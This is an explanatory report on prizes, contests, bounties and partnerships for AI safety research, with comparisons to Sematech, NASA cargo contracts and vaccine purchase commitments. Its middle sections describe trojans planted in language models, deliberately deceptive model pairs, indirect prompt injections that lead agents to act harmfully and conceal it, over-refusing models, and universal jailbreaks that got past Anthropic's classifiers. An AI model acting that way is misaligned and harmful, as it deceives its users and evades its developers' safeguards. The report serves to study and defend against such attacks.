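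Cybench, one of the three first-prize winners, contains 40 professional-level hacking exercises from "capture the flag" contests, in which players break into a system to find a hidden piece of text. By the time it won, the US and British governments' AI safety institutes and Anthropic were already using it to test advanced models. This is good evidence that the judges chose well, but it does little to show that the prize money got the test adopted. The chance of a prize may still have encouraged some teams to build their benchmarks.

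When Cybench came out in August 2024, the best model tested solved 17.5% of its exercises unaided. In February 2026, ten months after the award, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 could solve nearly all of them when given repeated attempts. A benchmark can therefore be worth funding and still need replacing within two years. SafeBench's prizes paid for the creation of benchmarks but did not oblige winners to replace them.

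### Finding planted flaws

Organisers can judge entries most easily when they have planted the flaws that entrants must find. The US intelligence research agency IARPA started the TrojAI programme in 2019 to work on detecting trojans, which are hidden behaviours that a model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger. An attacker can plant a trojan by adding training examples that pair the trigger with a wrong answer. A model might then read every stop sign correctly except those with a yellow sticker. TrojAI's research teams, which IARPA paid in advance, practised on clean and tampered models. The US standards agency NIST then ran their detectors on models it had kept back.

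The Trojan Detection Challenges were prize contests on a similar task, held in 2022 and 2023 at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. In the 2023 contest, organisers planted trojans in language models and told entrants which harmful outputs the triggers produced, and entrants had to work out the triggers. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan et al., 2024) reports that the leading methods scored only about 0.16 out of 1 for recovering the planted triggers, roughly what an entrant could get by submitting random sentences of the right kind. The methods were much better at finding other inputs that produced the same outputs.

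A defender who finds such an input has learned that the model can misbehave, but not whether anyone tampered with it. Contest results may also carry over poorly to models from other sources, because detectors trained on an organiser's examples may learn that organiser's way of planting trojans, and a real attacker won't supply training examples.

Two of the SafeBench winners continue this line of work. BackdoorLLM compares many ways of planting trojans across different models. Poser contains 324 pairs of models. In each pair, one model is trained to behave well consistently and the other to be deceptively misaligned, and researchers try to tell them apart using only their internal workings. This is close to the diamond problem, except that someone knows the right answer.

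### Predicting test results

Stanford University's AI Measurement Science (AIMS) group runs a contest that needs no judges. According to *The Predictive AI Evaluation Competition*, entrants predict whether a given AI system answered a given question correctly, without running the system. They submit a program, which the organisers run on up to 1,000 recorded answers that they have never released, to questions that do not appear in the public training data. Reliable predictions would help with forecasting what a model can do, one of the problems Kraprayoon thought companies had little reason to fund.

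Entries receive a Brier score, calculated separately for each AI system:

Brier score = average of (predicted probability − result)²

Each prediction is scored by its squared difference from the result, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower scores are better. A program that always predicts 0.5 scores 0.25. But if a system gets 90% of the questions right, a program that always predicts 0.9 scores 0.09 without using any information about the individual questions. Good entries will have to beat a constant guess like this by a clear margin.

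Stanford advertises no cash prize. The leading teams present their methods at a workshop, every team shares authorship of a paper on the contest, and the top ten must publish their code to appear in the final ranking. Entries closed on 30 November 2026 and the organisers planned to start reviewing the best ones the next day, so there are no results yet. Even a very good entry only predicts benchmark scores, which is easier than predicting how a system will fail in use.

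### Prizes for work already done

The Corrigibility Research Fund awards prizes for research that already exists, so it does not have to define success in advance. Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, runs the fund as a volunteer. According to *Corrigibility Prizes for Existing Work* (Harms, 2026), he gave out $27,000 in July 2026 and $48,000 in September, to about two dozen researchers in roughly a dozen teams. He hopes to award more than $60,000 in December.

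Rubi Hudson received $14,000 for *Corrigibility Transformation*, a paper that describes how to turn nearly any goal into a version that accepts changes made through approved channels. The International Conference on Machine Learning also selected the paper for its 2026 meeting, which suggests that Harms was not alone in thinking highly of it. Harms deliberately passed over the best-known thinkers on corrigibility in favour of people who were not yet well known. He told a sceptical commenter that he had also given some of the prize money to a critic of corrigibility.

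In *Announcing the Corrigibility Research Fund*, Harms argues that prizes reward work whose quality people can already see, require no application and may encourage more effort per dollar than grants. The last claim depends on researchers expecting to be paid. Hudson's paper came out in 2025, before the fund existed, so the fund cannot have caused it. The fund can only prompt additional work later, from people who now think a prize is likely. Harms seems to accept this, since he wants future prizes to be regular, predictable and large and describes the first ones as more ad hoc than he would like. Researchers will find it harder to count on the money because the fund's future is not guaranteed.

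### Newcomers and cheap ideas

Supporters of these prizes say they reach people whom grants miss. Dan Oblinger, commenting on an earlier contest, suspects that for every researcher with full-time funding for AI safety, there are ten qualified people with ideas who will never get it. Enthusiasm for such prizes dates back to at least late 2017, when a small AI Alignment Prize drew more than 40 entries and its organisers tripled the prize money from $5,000 to $15,000, as Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano announced.

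The entries give this claim some support. One participant in the latent knowledge contest, commenting on *ELK First Round Contest Winners*, described trying ideas that seemed to lead nowhere but learning some basics of modern machine learning. Thane Ruthenis won a prize in that contest and then $11,000 from AI Alignment Awards, the kind of continued involvement that organisers hope for. But the latent knowledge winners also included established researchers, such as Victoria Krakovna and two colleagues from DeepMind.

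Small grants can reach newcomers too. The Corrigibility Research Fund gave its first eight grants, worth $132,000, largely to people not established in AI safety, according to *Corrigibility Research Fund Grantees Round 1*. Two of these people first contacted Harms after hearing him on a podcast. The smallest grant was $1,500, less than many of the prizes.

The ideas look cheap. If the average latent knowledge proposal took 20 hours, a figure invented for illustration, the Center paid roughly $70 an hour for about 3,900 hours of work. Much larger prizes might be worse value. Rethink Priorities, a research group, roughly estimated in 2022 that a fairly successful $100 million alignment prize would cost about $570 per hour of research. That estimate took only about 16 hours to produce and was based on guesses about how much work the million-dollar Millennium Prizes in mathematics had attracted,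 so it is useful mainly as a warning about scaling up prizes.

Precise goals further lower the cost of attracting entries. A 2023 contest in which AI agents had to cooperate with unfamiliar partners drew 672 submissions from 117 teams for $10,000 in pr
izes, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation. That is about $85 per team, compared with nearly $1,400 per latent knowledge proposal. Because a program could score the agents, teams could enter repeatedly without adding work for human judges. These figures don't measure the value of the ideas, and most of the latent knowledge proposals repeated ideas the Center had already thought of.

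### Short work, judging and careers

Critics object that contests like these reward short pieces of work. When AI Alignment Awards asked for 500 words, a corrigibility researcher replied that this was an essay contest, and that calling it a research contest might offend actual researchers. Sam Bowman, who was helping to run the Inverse Scaling Prize, worried that large sums, subjective criteria and judges from a small community would look "pretty fishy" to established scientists. He thought his own contest shared some of these problems but reduced them with more precise criteria and a broader panel.

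The organisers answered that nobody had yet defined the core problems of alignment well enough to write precise criteria. They were probably right, but that made a prize a doubtful way to make progress on those problems, rather than to get people interested in them. Rethink Priorities reports that earlier safety contests drew more entrants when the topic was part of mainstream research, so funders may do better to wait until a well-cited paper has formalised a problem before offering a very large prize for it. SafeBench's winners had produced complete papers with code and data, which shows that prizes can reward long projects.

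Judging is a burden for both prizes and grants. Harms received more than 100 grant applications and found many of them painful to read because AI had obviously written them. *How I'm Evaluating Corrigibility Grant Applications* describes how he had Anthropic's Claude separately assess 93 of them, which took about 13 hours. After reviewing their disagreements, he changed his own verdict on about 13% of the applications. That is a lot of reversals for a sole judge, and most contests never check their decisions this way. Retroactive prizes need no applications, but the judge has to find the work, and Harms missed Hudson's paper when it first came out.

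The critics' strongest argument is about careers. The fund's first two rounds of prizes averaged about $3,000 per researcher, while the typical applicant for one of its grants asked for $25,000. Hudson, who won one of the fund's larger prizes, also needed a $20,000 grant to keep a new research group going, and Harms hoped that bigger funders would add to it. The two awards total $34,000, which would not pay one researcher for a year in most rich countries. Harms intends grants to start projects and prizes to reward those that turn out well. Cambridge Digital Minds' *Inter-AI Morality Prize*, which is open until May 2027 and concerns how AI systems treat one another, similarly offers follow-on funding in addition to a first prize of $20,000.

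Nobody seems to have tracked whether the winners of these contests stayed in the field more often than similar people who lost. In 2022, Rethink Priorities noted that funders lacked information about how well earlier safety prizes had worked. A follow-up of the 197 latent knowledge proposals would be cheap and would provide better evidence on the newcomer argument than another contest.

AI may soon weaken the case for paying people for short pieces of measurable work. Chen and colleagues had AI agents devise training methods to reduce ten known failures, such as deception and flattery, and gave 28 experienced researchers up to eight hours to do the same. The best AI methods beat the humans' on the benchmarks, and starting the agents from human ideas did not help. A funder with a clear benchmark might now get more from a day of computing than from a day of an entrant's work. The study deliberately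 chose failures that a benchmark could score, so its approach does not apply to questions like ELK, where the organisers would still have to read every proposal, including those written by AI.

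## Paying people to break AI models: red-teaming contests and bounties

Breaking AI models is one kind of short, measurable work that AI companies still pay people to do. Red teaming means attacking a system with permission to find its weaknesses. In a red-teaming contest, unlike DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, the AI model is the target and the attackers are mostly people.

### How a contest works

The organiser chooses the models and gives entrants access to them, usually with simulated tools and data so that a successful attack harms nobody. It also has to define what counts as a break. In one scenario from a 2025 contest, the model plays a medical clerk who can look up 100 patients but must never give one patient's records to another. An entrant scores a break by getting the model to hand over another patient's records. If entrants are trying to extract forbidden information, the organiser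 must also decide how detailed an answer has to be to count.

Software normally judges an attempt first. A simple program can check whether an agent used a forbidden tool, but grading a written answer requires another language model, which can make mistakes. Gray Swan, a security company that runs many of these contests, typically gives entrants an instant verdict and lets them appeal to its staff and invited experts.

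Organisers can pay for each successful attack, for the first one or for a high rank. Paying for each attack keeps people working after someone else has succeeded, but it also rewards them for repeating one attack with small changes. Organisers also decide who receives the attacks. Developers need them to repair their models, but criminals could use them too, so organisers rarely publish the full set.

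### Gray Swan's agent contests

In March and April 2025, Gray Swan ran a month-long contest on AI agents with the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. Their paper, *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), reports that almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models in 44 scenarios. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, and entrants broke every model on every target behaviour. The paper's average success rate of 12.7% is per user session. Dividing successful attempts by total attempts gives about 3.4%.

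The prize money totalled $171,800, or less than $3 per break. Most of it rewarded the number of breaks, speed and first breaks. Under Gray Swan's prize rules, the first 50 newcomers to break a model received $100 each, and the ten people with the most breaks were eligible for fast-tracked job interviews at Gray Swan and AISI. Another $10,000 went to people who caught models refusing harmless requests. A contest that counts only breaks favours a model that refuses everything, because nobody can break it.

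Gray Swan held a second agent contest in late 2025, with $40,000 in prizes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports 8,648 breaks from about 272,000 attempts by 464 people on 13 models. This time entrants could attack only through material the agent read during its task, such as an email or a web page. In most scenarios, an attack counted as a break only if the agent took a harmful action and gave no sign of it in its final reply. Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The overall rate of 3.2% is close to the spring figure, but comparing the two reveals little about progress because the models, scenarios and definition of a break had all changed.

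For every model, the number of successful attacks rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, so entrants had not run out of successful attacks when the contest ended. They broke even Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios. Skill was also very uneven. Of the five families of attack that worked most widely, four each came from a single person.

Dziemian and colleagues caution that their success rates are an upper bound for attacks of this kind, because entrants could read the agent's conversation and knew which action to aim for. Real attackers usually have to guess. But an agent may read thousands of outside documents a day, so even a success rate well below 0.5% could matter if many of those documents contained attacks.

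### Anthropic's bounty and public test

Anthropic used a bounty to test a single defence, its classifiers, which are additional AI models that screen what users ask Claude and what Claude answers. The company wanted to know whether anyone could find a universal jailbreak, a way of prompting that gets past the safeguards on nearly every dangerous question in a field. A model with that weakness could guide a novice through a long process such as making a weapon.

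*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic invited 405 of 800 applicants to try to get a safeguarded model to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. About 183 of those invited took an active part. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 per report and counted an answer if it contained at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. Participants submitted 113 reports, none of which covered all ten questions. Anthropic estimated from usage logs that they spent 4,720 hours (plausible range 3,242 to 7,417). It paid out $95,000, or about $20 an hour.

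That result applied to a prototype that refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which would have made it useless as a product. The most successful reports mainly exploited weaknesses in the grading rather than in the classifiers. One report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but Anthropic traced it to a software error that let some text through after a classifier had flagged it. By that account, the classifier worked but the system as a whole still failed, since a real attacker could have used the same error.

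In February 2025 Anthropic opened a week-long public test with eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports 339 participants, all of whom got past the first question, so more people may have tried. They spent about 3,700 hours on the test in total. Nobody got past all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Two days into the test, Anthropic announced prizes of $10,000 and $20,000. It paid $55,000 in total, including awards to two people who had not qualified under its rules.

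The automated grader had some problems here too, declining to grade about 1% of submissions overall and 10% of those for the fourth question. Anthropic calculated that rerunning the grader would have changed the outcome of 0.26% of all submissions.

### OpenAI's contest on an open-weight model

OpenAI ran a contest that rewarded written findings rather than the number of successful attacks. According to Infosecurity Magazine, it launched the $500,000 contest in August 2025, on the same day it released gpt-oss-20b, a model that anyone can download and run on a good laptop. The contest ran on Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions. Entrants had to report weaknesses that nobody had identified before, and judges scored them on severity, breadth, novelty and how easily others could reproduce them. The judges included people from OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI.

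*Top 20 in OpenAI's Red-Teaming Challenge* (2025), by MCML, a German research centre whose team did well, reports more than 5,900 participants and over 600 entries. Holistic AI, one of the winners, says ten entries won, which works out at $50,000 each.

| | Gray Swan and AISI | Anthropic's bounty | Anthropic's public test | OpenAI on Kaggle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 22 models | One prototype | One guarded model | One open-weight model |
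| People | Almost 2,000 | About 183 active | 339 | More than 5,900 |
| Recorded effort | 1.8 million attempts | About 4,720 hours | About 3,700 hours | No common record |
| Prize money | $171,800 | $95,000 | $55,000 | $500,000 |
| Result | More than 62,000 breaks | No universal jailbreak | One universal jailbreak | Ten winning reports |

Entrants could run OpenAI's model on their own computers, so the company had no central log of failed attempts and could not calculate a success rate. It also could not repair copies that people had already downloaded, though the findings could help with the next model or with safeguards that users add themselves. A contest that opens on release day is too late to inform the decision to release. *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals* (Weedon, 2025) connects the contest to evaluating models alongside rapid product releases.

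### The $300,000 relaunch

Gray Swan repeated its contest on attacks through outside material several times in 2026. In October it relaunched its platform with a larger version of the contest, offering $300,000 and sponsored by Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI. According to Kahn's *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (2026), new scenarios came out each week until 2 November. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says that Beam was among the targets and that the company joined to support safety work and improve future models.

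Gray Swan's *Latest News* advertised a "largest-ever prize pool". It is the largest of any Gray Swan contest, but OpenAI had offered a larger one of $500,000. A full account of the new Gray Swan contest may take months, since the paper on the late-2025 contest appeared in March 2026.

Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that fewer people are now both able and willing to do this work. The best performer on the original platform was a lawyer from Melbourne who was good at persuading models to break their rules. Attacking agents takes more technical skill, because entrants have to set up the attack inside a working environment. The new platform therefore offers beginners' challenges and training certificates. If later contests produce fewer breaks, it will be hard to tell whether the models improved or fewer skilled attackers took part.

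### What an unbroken model shows

A red-teaming contest can prove that a model has a weakness, at least under the contest's conditions, but it can't prove that the model has none, because other participants, or the same ones with more time or pay, might have found one.

A simple calculation shows how weak that evidence can be. Suppose every hour of attack has the same small chance p of producing a universal jailbreak. The chance of finding none in n hours is

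(1 − p)ⁿ

The chance of finding no jailbreak in n hours stays above 5% as long as the hourly rate of jailbreaks, p, is less than about 3/n. With Anthropic's 4,720 hours, the true rate could have been as high as one jailbreak per 1,600 hours. Ten people working full time would put in 1,600 hours in a month, and at that rate they would have a 63% chance of finding at least one jailbreak. The public test, which used different questions, produced one universal jailbreak in 3,700 hours.

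The size of the reward matters too. At one jailbreak per 1,600 hours, Anthropic's maximum payment of $15,000 would come to about $9 an hour. Few skilled people would persist for that, but someone who wanted the forbidden information might. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that better incentives might have led participants to stronger attacks, since an answer with half the full detail earned the money. Gray Swan's contests also pay modestly. According to its rankings, its all-time top earner had won $10,870 by October 2025, and the top 15 had taken nearly a third of roughly $350,000 in prize money.

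The hours in the calculation are also not equal, because some attackers are far better than others. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants in Anthropic's later bounties sent 569,000 queries to one version of the classifiers without finding a universal jailbreak, meaning one that worked on every question. Experts outside the bounties then found universal jailbreaks for the same version, using automated tools and a lot of effort. Real attackers would not follow rules like those of Gray Swan's 2025 contests, which banned automated tools and barred entrants from Russia, North Korea and three other countries.

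In other ways, contests make attacks easier than they would be in the real world. Participants learned from Anthropic's grader almost at once whether an answer was good enough, while a would-be weapon maker might learn this only by trying the instructions. Anthropic also left its classifiers unchanged during the public test, although in normal use it could investigate repeated attempts and fix a weakness.

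### Developers as sponsors

The companies whose models are being attacked often help write the rules, pay the prizes and keep the data. A developer that wanted a reassuring result could choose easy questions, set a strict standard for what counts as a break or offer too little money to attract experts. Gray Swan has a commercial interest as well, because it sells testing to the same companies. It also runs private contests for them, in which participants sign non-disclosure agreements.

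Government involvement addresses part of this concern. AISI was the main sponsor of the spring 2025 contest. According to Gray Swan, AISI also helped calibrate the automated judge and handled every appeal that needed a human reviewer. The US AI Safety Institute joined as a co-judge, but Gray Swan (2025) announced this only on 2 April, four days before the contest closed, so the institute can have had little influence on the design.

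Publication helps because it lets readers compare companies' results. The paper on the second contest ranks models by name, and NIST, which houses the renamed US institute, reported in its own summary that entrants had broken every model. Employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta are among the paper's co-authors. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models did well, while Meta's was in the weaker open-weight group. Entrants saw only anonymous labels for the models, which made it harder to favour or single out a company.

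Outsiders cannot check most of the data. Each participating developer received the attacks on its own models and on open-weight ones, and the two government institutes received everything. The public got the testing software and 95 attacks that worked on one open-weight model but on none of the closed ones. Withholding the rest limits misuse and keeps the attacks usable as a held-out test, so giving the full set to government institutes is a sensible compromise.

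Outsiders had less control over Anthropic's tests. The company chose the questions, set the pay, ran the grader and decided which successful entries counted as universal. It published unfavourable results in its papers, including the prototype's refusal rate and the experts' later success, but readers depend on its willingness to disclose such results.

### Evidence of improvement

The best evidence that paid attacks led to better defences also comes from Anthropic. Cunningham and colleagues report that further testing of the original design exposed weaknesses, which Anthropic addressed by having one classifier read questions and answers together. They then compared four versions by counting serious breaks, meaning attacks that got the model to answer more than five of eight questions in sufficient detail.

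| Version of the classifiers | Serious breaks | Attack queries | Breaks per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks questions and answers separately | 13 | 695,000 | 19 |
| Reads them together | 2 | 226,000 | 9 |
| Adds a cheap first check | 5 | 569,000 | 9 |
| Uses Claude's internal activity for the first check | 1 | 198,000 | 5 |

The newest version refused only 0.05% of ordinary queries, so its strength did not come from excessive caution like the prototype's. But one break is very little data. If the newest version were no better than the oldest, there would still be about a 12% chance of seeing one break or none in 198,000 queries. The three later versions together had eight breaks in nearly a million queries, which is stronger evidence of improvement. The comparison is not exact, because Anthropic also raised the top reward to $35,000 and replaced half the questions during the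 programme.

Evidence from the agent contests is harder to interpret. Dziemian and colleagues replayed 2,679 successful attacks and found that 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 16% on the newer Gemini 3 Pro. The gap probably overstates the improvement, because some of the attacks were selected for having beaten the older model and none had been aimed at the newer one. It also doesn't show that Google used contest data to improve the model. Fredrikson says that developers have made their models much more robust since his first contest in 2024, when a clever attacker could usually break even the best ones within about a day. But developers had many reasons besides the contests to make their models more robust, including their own testing.

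OpenAI has begun to automate the search for weaknesses. Its *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model it trained to attack other models, because existing red-teaming methods did not scale and its latest models had already mastered the common robustness tests. A developer with such a tool has little reason to pay people for weaknesses the tool can find. A prize would make more sense for breaks that the automated attacker had missed, and it would probably have to pay far more than $3 for each.

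## Partnerships and purchase guarantees outside AI: Sematech, NASA cargo and vaccines

Red-teaming contests bring AI companies and government institutes together for a few weeks at a time. Partnerships and purchase guarantees for computer chips, spaceflight and vaccines have lasted for years and involved much more money, so there is better evidence of what they achieved.

### Sematech

American chip makers lost a large share of the world market to Japan in the 1980s. In August 1987 a group of them founded Sematech, a consortium to research better ways of making chips. It soon had fourteen members, including Intel, IBM and Texas Instruments. The Department of Defense, which worried about relying on foreign chips, matched the members' contributions with up to $100 million a year. *High-tech R&D subsidies* (Irwin and Klenow, 1996) reports that each member paid 1% of its chip sales, with a minimum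 of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million. Members also lent Sematech more than half of its 400 technical staff.

Sematech first planned to spend over 80% of its budget in-house, mainly on a factory to demonstrate new methods. DARPA, which oversaw the federal money, doubted the plan and insisted that at least 20% go to outside research, according to *Lessons Learned From SEMATECH* (1992), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. In 1989 an internal study found that members intended to buy less than 40% of the equipment for their advanced factories from American suppliers. By then, four of the top five equipment suppliers were Japanese, according to GAO's *SEMATECH's Efforts to Strengthen the U.S. Semiconductor Industry* (1990).

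Sematech therefore turned to strengthening the suppliers. By 1991 it was spending about 48% of its budget on outside research, done mostly by equipment and materials companies, and its own factory was running at about 60% of capacity. GAO concluded that Sematech might have built a cheaper factory if it had studied the suppliers properly at the start. Three members left in 1992 and 1993, complaining that a consortium set up to develop chip-making processes was now giving cash to equipment companies.

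In 1992 Sematech was on schedule to show that it could make advanced chips using only American equipment. It had originally promised to restore American leadership in chip manufacturing, but Japanese companies still made chips more cheaply because fewer of theirs were defective. American producers did recover market share, though Irwin and Klenow point to other possible causes, including a weaker dollar, a trade agreement with Japan and growing demand for microprocessors.

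### What lower research spending can mean

Irwin and Klenow compared the research spending of Sematech's members with that of other American chip companies between 1970 and 1993, allowing for lasting differences between firms and for industry-wide changes each year. They estimated that Sematech led its members to cut total research spending, including their contributions to Sematech, by about 1.4% of sales, or $300 million a year.

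A cut like that could be good or bad. Suppose fourteen companies each spend $10 million testing the same machine. If Sematech tests it once and shares the results, spending falls from $140 million to $10 million and nobody learns any less. If instead the companies were working on fourteen different problems, and thirteen dropped their projects to rely on the consortium's, spending would fall by the same $130 million. The companies' accounts would look the same as in the first case, but thirteen problems would go unstudied.

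The companies' output would be better evidence, but the labour productivity figures Irwin and Klenow examined varied too much from year to year to reveal any effect. They still thought reduced duplication was the more likely explanation for the lower spending. The alternative they considered, that Sematech committed members to research that also benefits rivals, would have raised spending. They added that such savings do not justify a subsidy, because companies have every reason to pay for shared research themselves if it saves them money.

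In *SEMATECH Revisited*, Flamm and Wang (2003) dispute both steps. When companies share the early stages of research, later projects that none would have started alone can become profitable, so a successful consortium might raise spending. A subsidy can be worthwhile even when companies only share results, because an inventor rarely captures the full value of an invention.

Flamm and Wang also found mistakes in the original study, including results printed under the wrong headings. Its sample of 71 firms included only six Sematech members, and a dozen of the firms were not directly involved in making chips. After adding 46 firms and extending the data to 1998, Flamm and Wang still found signs of a modest fall in members' spending. But the estimates were imprecise and changed with the choice of firms and years, so the $300 million figure is a rough estimate.

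Federal funding ended in 1996, and members then paid more than they had before. Flamm and Wang consider this the only certain sign that many members found Sematech worthwhile. The increase also weakens the case that the subsidy was still needed by then, although companies might not have trusted one another enough to start the consortium without it. About 80% of the research money went to projects meant to produce usable results within one to three years, according to *Models for an Ultraviolet-C Research and Development Consortium*. Companies are more likely to pay for such work themselves than for basic research.

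### Cargo for the space station

NASA planned to retire the Space Shuttle in 2010, which would leave the International Space Station about 40 tonnes short of the cargo it would need by 2015. NASA budgeted $500 million to help companies develop their own rockets and cargo spacecraft, and used its other transaction authority instead of an ordinary procurement contract.

GAO's *Commercial Partners Are Making Progress, but Face Aggressive Schedules* (2009) describes the milestone payments. Each company proposed a series of steps, such as a design review or a demonstration flight, and agreed with NASA on a fixed payment for each. NASA paid only when the company had completed the step. If the work cost more than expected, the company had to cover the difference.

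In 2006 NASA awarded SpaceX an agreement worth $278 million and Rocketplane Kistler one worth $207 million. NASA wanted private investors to share the risk, so the milestones included raising money. Rocketplane Kistler completed its first technical steps, but it had to raise $500 million by May 2007 and had found only $300 million by July. NASA ended the company's agreement in October and replaced it four months later with a $170 million agreement with Orbital Sciences. Because NASA had not paid for unfinished milestones, the original budget could still cover both SpaceX and Orbital.

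Rocketplane Kistler blamed its failure partly on NASA's refusal to guarantee that it would buy deliveries once the spacecraft worked, according to *Commercial Orbital Transportation Services* (Hackler and Wright, 2014), NASA's history of the programme. Without that guarantee, investors could not be sure of a customer. The company was also seeking money just as the American mortgage crisis began, so its explanation is hard to test. NASA did order deliveries from SpaceX and Orbital in December 2008, before either had flown to the International Space Station. Those first contracts eventually covered 31 missions worth $5.9 billion, according to *Audit of Commercial Resupply Services to the International Space Station* (NASA OIG, 2018), by the agency's inspector general.

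SpaceX's Dragon reached the International Space Station in May 2012 and Orbital's Cygnus in September 2013, both at least two years later than first planned. NASA raised each agreement by $118 million and spent about $800 million in total, so the fixed payments did not keep the programme within its original budget.

The companies spent more than NASA did. Zapata's *An Assessment of Cost Improvements in the NASA COTS/CRS Program* puts SpaceX's own investment at $454 million and Orbital's at $590 million. Together they spent about $1.30 for each dollar from NASA, well below the three-to-one ratio that the White House now wants from federal programmes. Even the $1.30 depended partly on later public spending, since the companies could expect to recover their investment from NASA's delivery contracts.

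Milestones protect a buyer only if it makes sure the work is finished before paying, and NASA was less strict about payment under those contracts. Shortly before Orbital's demonstration flight, the inspector general found that NASA was on track to pay the company up to 70% of the money for its first six deliveries, SpaceNews reported. NASA later used fixed-price contracts for carrying astronauts, with mixed results. In June 2026 the inspector general found that NASA had been overconfident in Boeing, whose Starliner capsule is still not in regular service, and questioned $128 million in premature payments.

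### Was it ten times cheaper?

The best-known evidence for the cargo programme is a comparison between the development cost of SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket and the predictions of NASA's cost model. SpaceX spent about $300 million on Falcon 9 and $90 million on the earlier Falcon 1, which contributed to Falcon 9's design, and NASA verified both figures. NASA's *Falcon 9 Launch Vehicle NAFCOM Cost Estimates* (2011) gives the predictions, in 2010 dollars.

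| | Cost of developing Falcon 9 |
|---|---|
| First estimate, traditional NASA approach | $3,977 million |
| First estimate, more commercial approach | $1,695 million |
| Revised estimate, cost-plus contract | $1,383 million |
| Revised estimate, fixed-price contract | $443 million |
| Actual cost, including Falcon 1 | About $390 million |

Under a cost-plus contract, the government pays whatever the work costs plus a fee. The claim that SpaceX was ten times cheaper compares the actual cost with the first estimate in the table. But NASA revised its figures after visiting the company, because the first inputs had listed part of the rocket's structure as electronics and understated how much existing hardware SpaceX was reusing. The revised cost-plus estimate is about three and a half times the actual cost.

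Even that may be too generous, because about half of the gap between the two revised estimates consists of the contractor's fee, programme support and a reserve for unexpected problems, which NASA left out of the fixed-price figure. A company working for a fixed price can also run into unexpected problems, and has to pay for them itself. The close match between the lowest estimate and the actual cost is weak support for the model, because NASA already knew what SpaceX had spent when it made the revision. NASA also acknowledged that the model's database contained no commercial projects.

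The comparison also cannot separate the effect of milestone payments from the effect of choosing SpaceX. The company attributed its low costs to a small workforce, few layers of management and doing most of the work itself. It estimated that each dollar of work would have cost $3 to $5 if subcontracted. NASA did not analyse the cost difference in detail. Zapata also calculated the price of delivered cargo. In 2017 dollars, the two companies charged roughly $89,000 and $135,000 per kilogram, including the cost of failed launches, compared with about $272,000 on the Shuttle.

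### A guaranteed price for pneumococcal vaccines

NASA paid for part of the development work and later bought the service. An advance market commitment pays only for the finished product. The first large one was for vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis and was killing hundreds of thousands of young children a year, mostly in poor countries. In 2007 Italy, Britain, Canada, Russia, Norway and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion to supplement what manufacturers would earn from selling the vaccines in those countries.

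The commitment took effect in 2009, with a target of 200 million doses a year. A manufacturer that promised to supply a share of that target for ten years could claim the same share of the donors' $1.5 billion fund. It received $7 a dose at first, half from the fund. Once its share of the fund ran out, it had to keep supplying doses for no more than $3.50 each.

GSK and Pfizer signed the first agreements in 2010. Each promised 30 million doses a year, which was 15% of the target, so each could claim $225 million. At $3.50 a dose, that money would last for about 64 million doses, roughly a fifth of the 300 million each company had promised over ten years. If countries ordered every dose, the average price would be $4.25.

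The long contract gave manufacturers a reason to build extra capacity, because buyers could not bargain the price down once a factory was finished. The donors also made payment depend on demand from the countries and guaranteed orders for only a small part of the promised supply, so a vaccine that met the technical standard but that no country wanted would have earned little.

Economists and campaigners disagree about what the $1.5 billion achieved. The commitment cannot have caused the invention of the first two vaccines, because European regulators approved both in 2009, before either company signed, and Wyeth, which Pfizer later bought, had been selling an earlier version in the United States since 2000. Médecins Sans Frontières complained that the price was too high and that the subsidy went to companies already making large profits from these vaccines in rich countries.

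Kremer, Levin and Snyder defended the commitment in *Advance Market Commitments* (2020) mainly as a way to speed up supply. They found that pneumococcal vaccination in the poor countries covered by the scheme caught up with the global rate about five years faster than vaccination against rotavirus, which had no such commitment. The comparison is useful, but it involves only one other vaccine, and rotavirus vaccines had supply and safety problems of their own.

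A third vaccine, from the Serum Institute of India, came closer to what the idea's supporters had hoped for. The World Health Organization approved it for international purchase in December 2019, and the company offered it for as little as $2 a dose. The promise of a market may have encouraged the work, but Gates Foundation grants also paid for part of the development, so the result cannot be credited to pull funding alone.

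### Operation Warp Speed

In May 2020, the US government launched Operation Warp Speed, which deliberately combined the two kinds of funding to produce Covid-19 vaccines. Companies normally wait for trial results before building production lines, but Warp Speed paid them to start making doses while trials were still running, and accepted that it might have to throw the doses away.

The government backed six vaccines, two for each of three technologies. If each had an independent 30% chance of succeeding quickly (a figure invented for illustration), the chance that at least one would do so was 88%. Two vaccines based on the same technology might fail for the same reason, so spreading the money across three technologies made the assumption of independence more realistic. By the end of February 2021, regulators had authorised three of the six. The government also spent large sums on vaccines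 that arrived too late to matter much in the United States, which was a predictable cost of backing several at once.

Moderna and Pfizer, whose vaccines used the same technology, received different kinds of support. Moderna had never brought a product to market. The US government committed about $955 million to its development work and another $1.5 billion for 100 million doses. Pfizer refused American development money and accepted only a $1.95 billion order for 100 million doses, payable if regulators authorised the vaccine and the company delivered it. Its German partner, BioNTech, received development funding from the German government.

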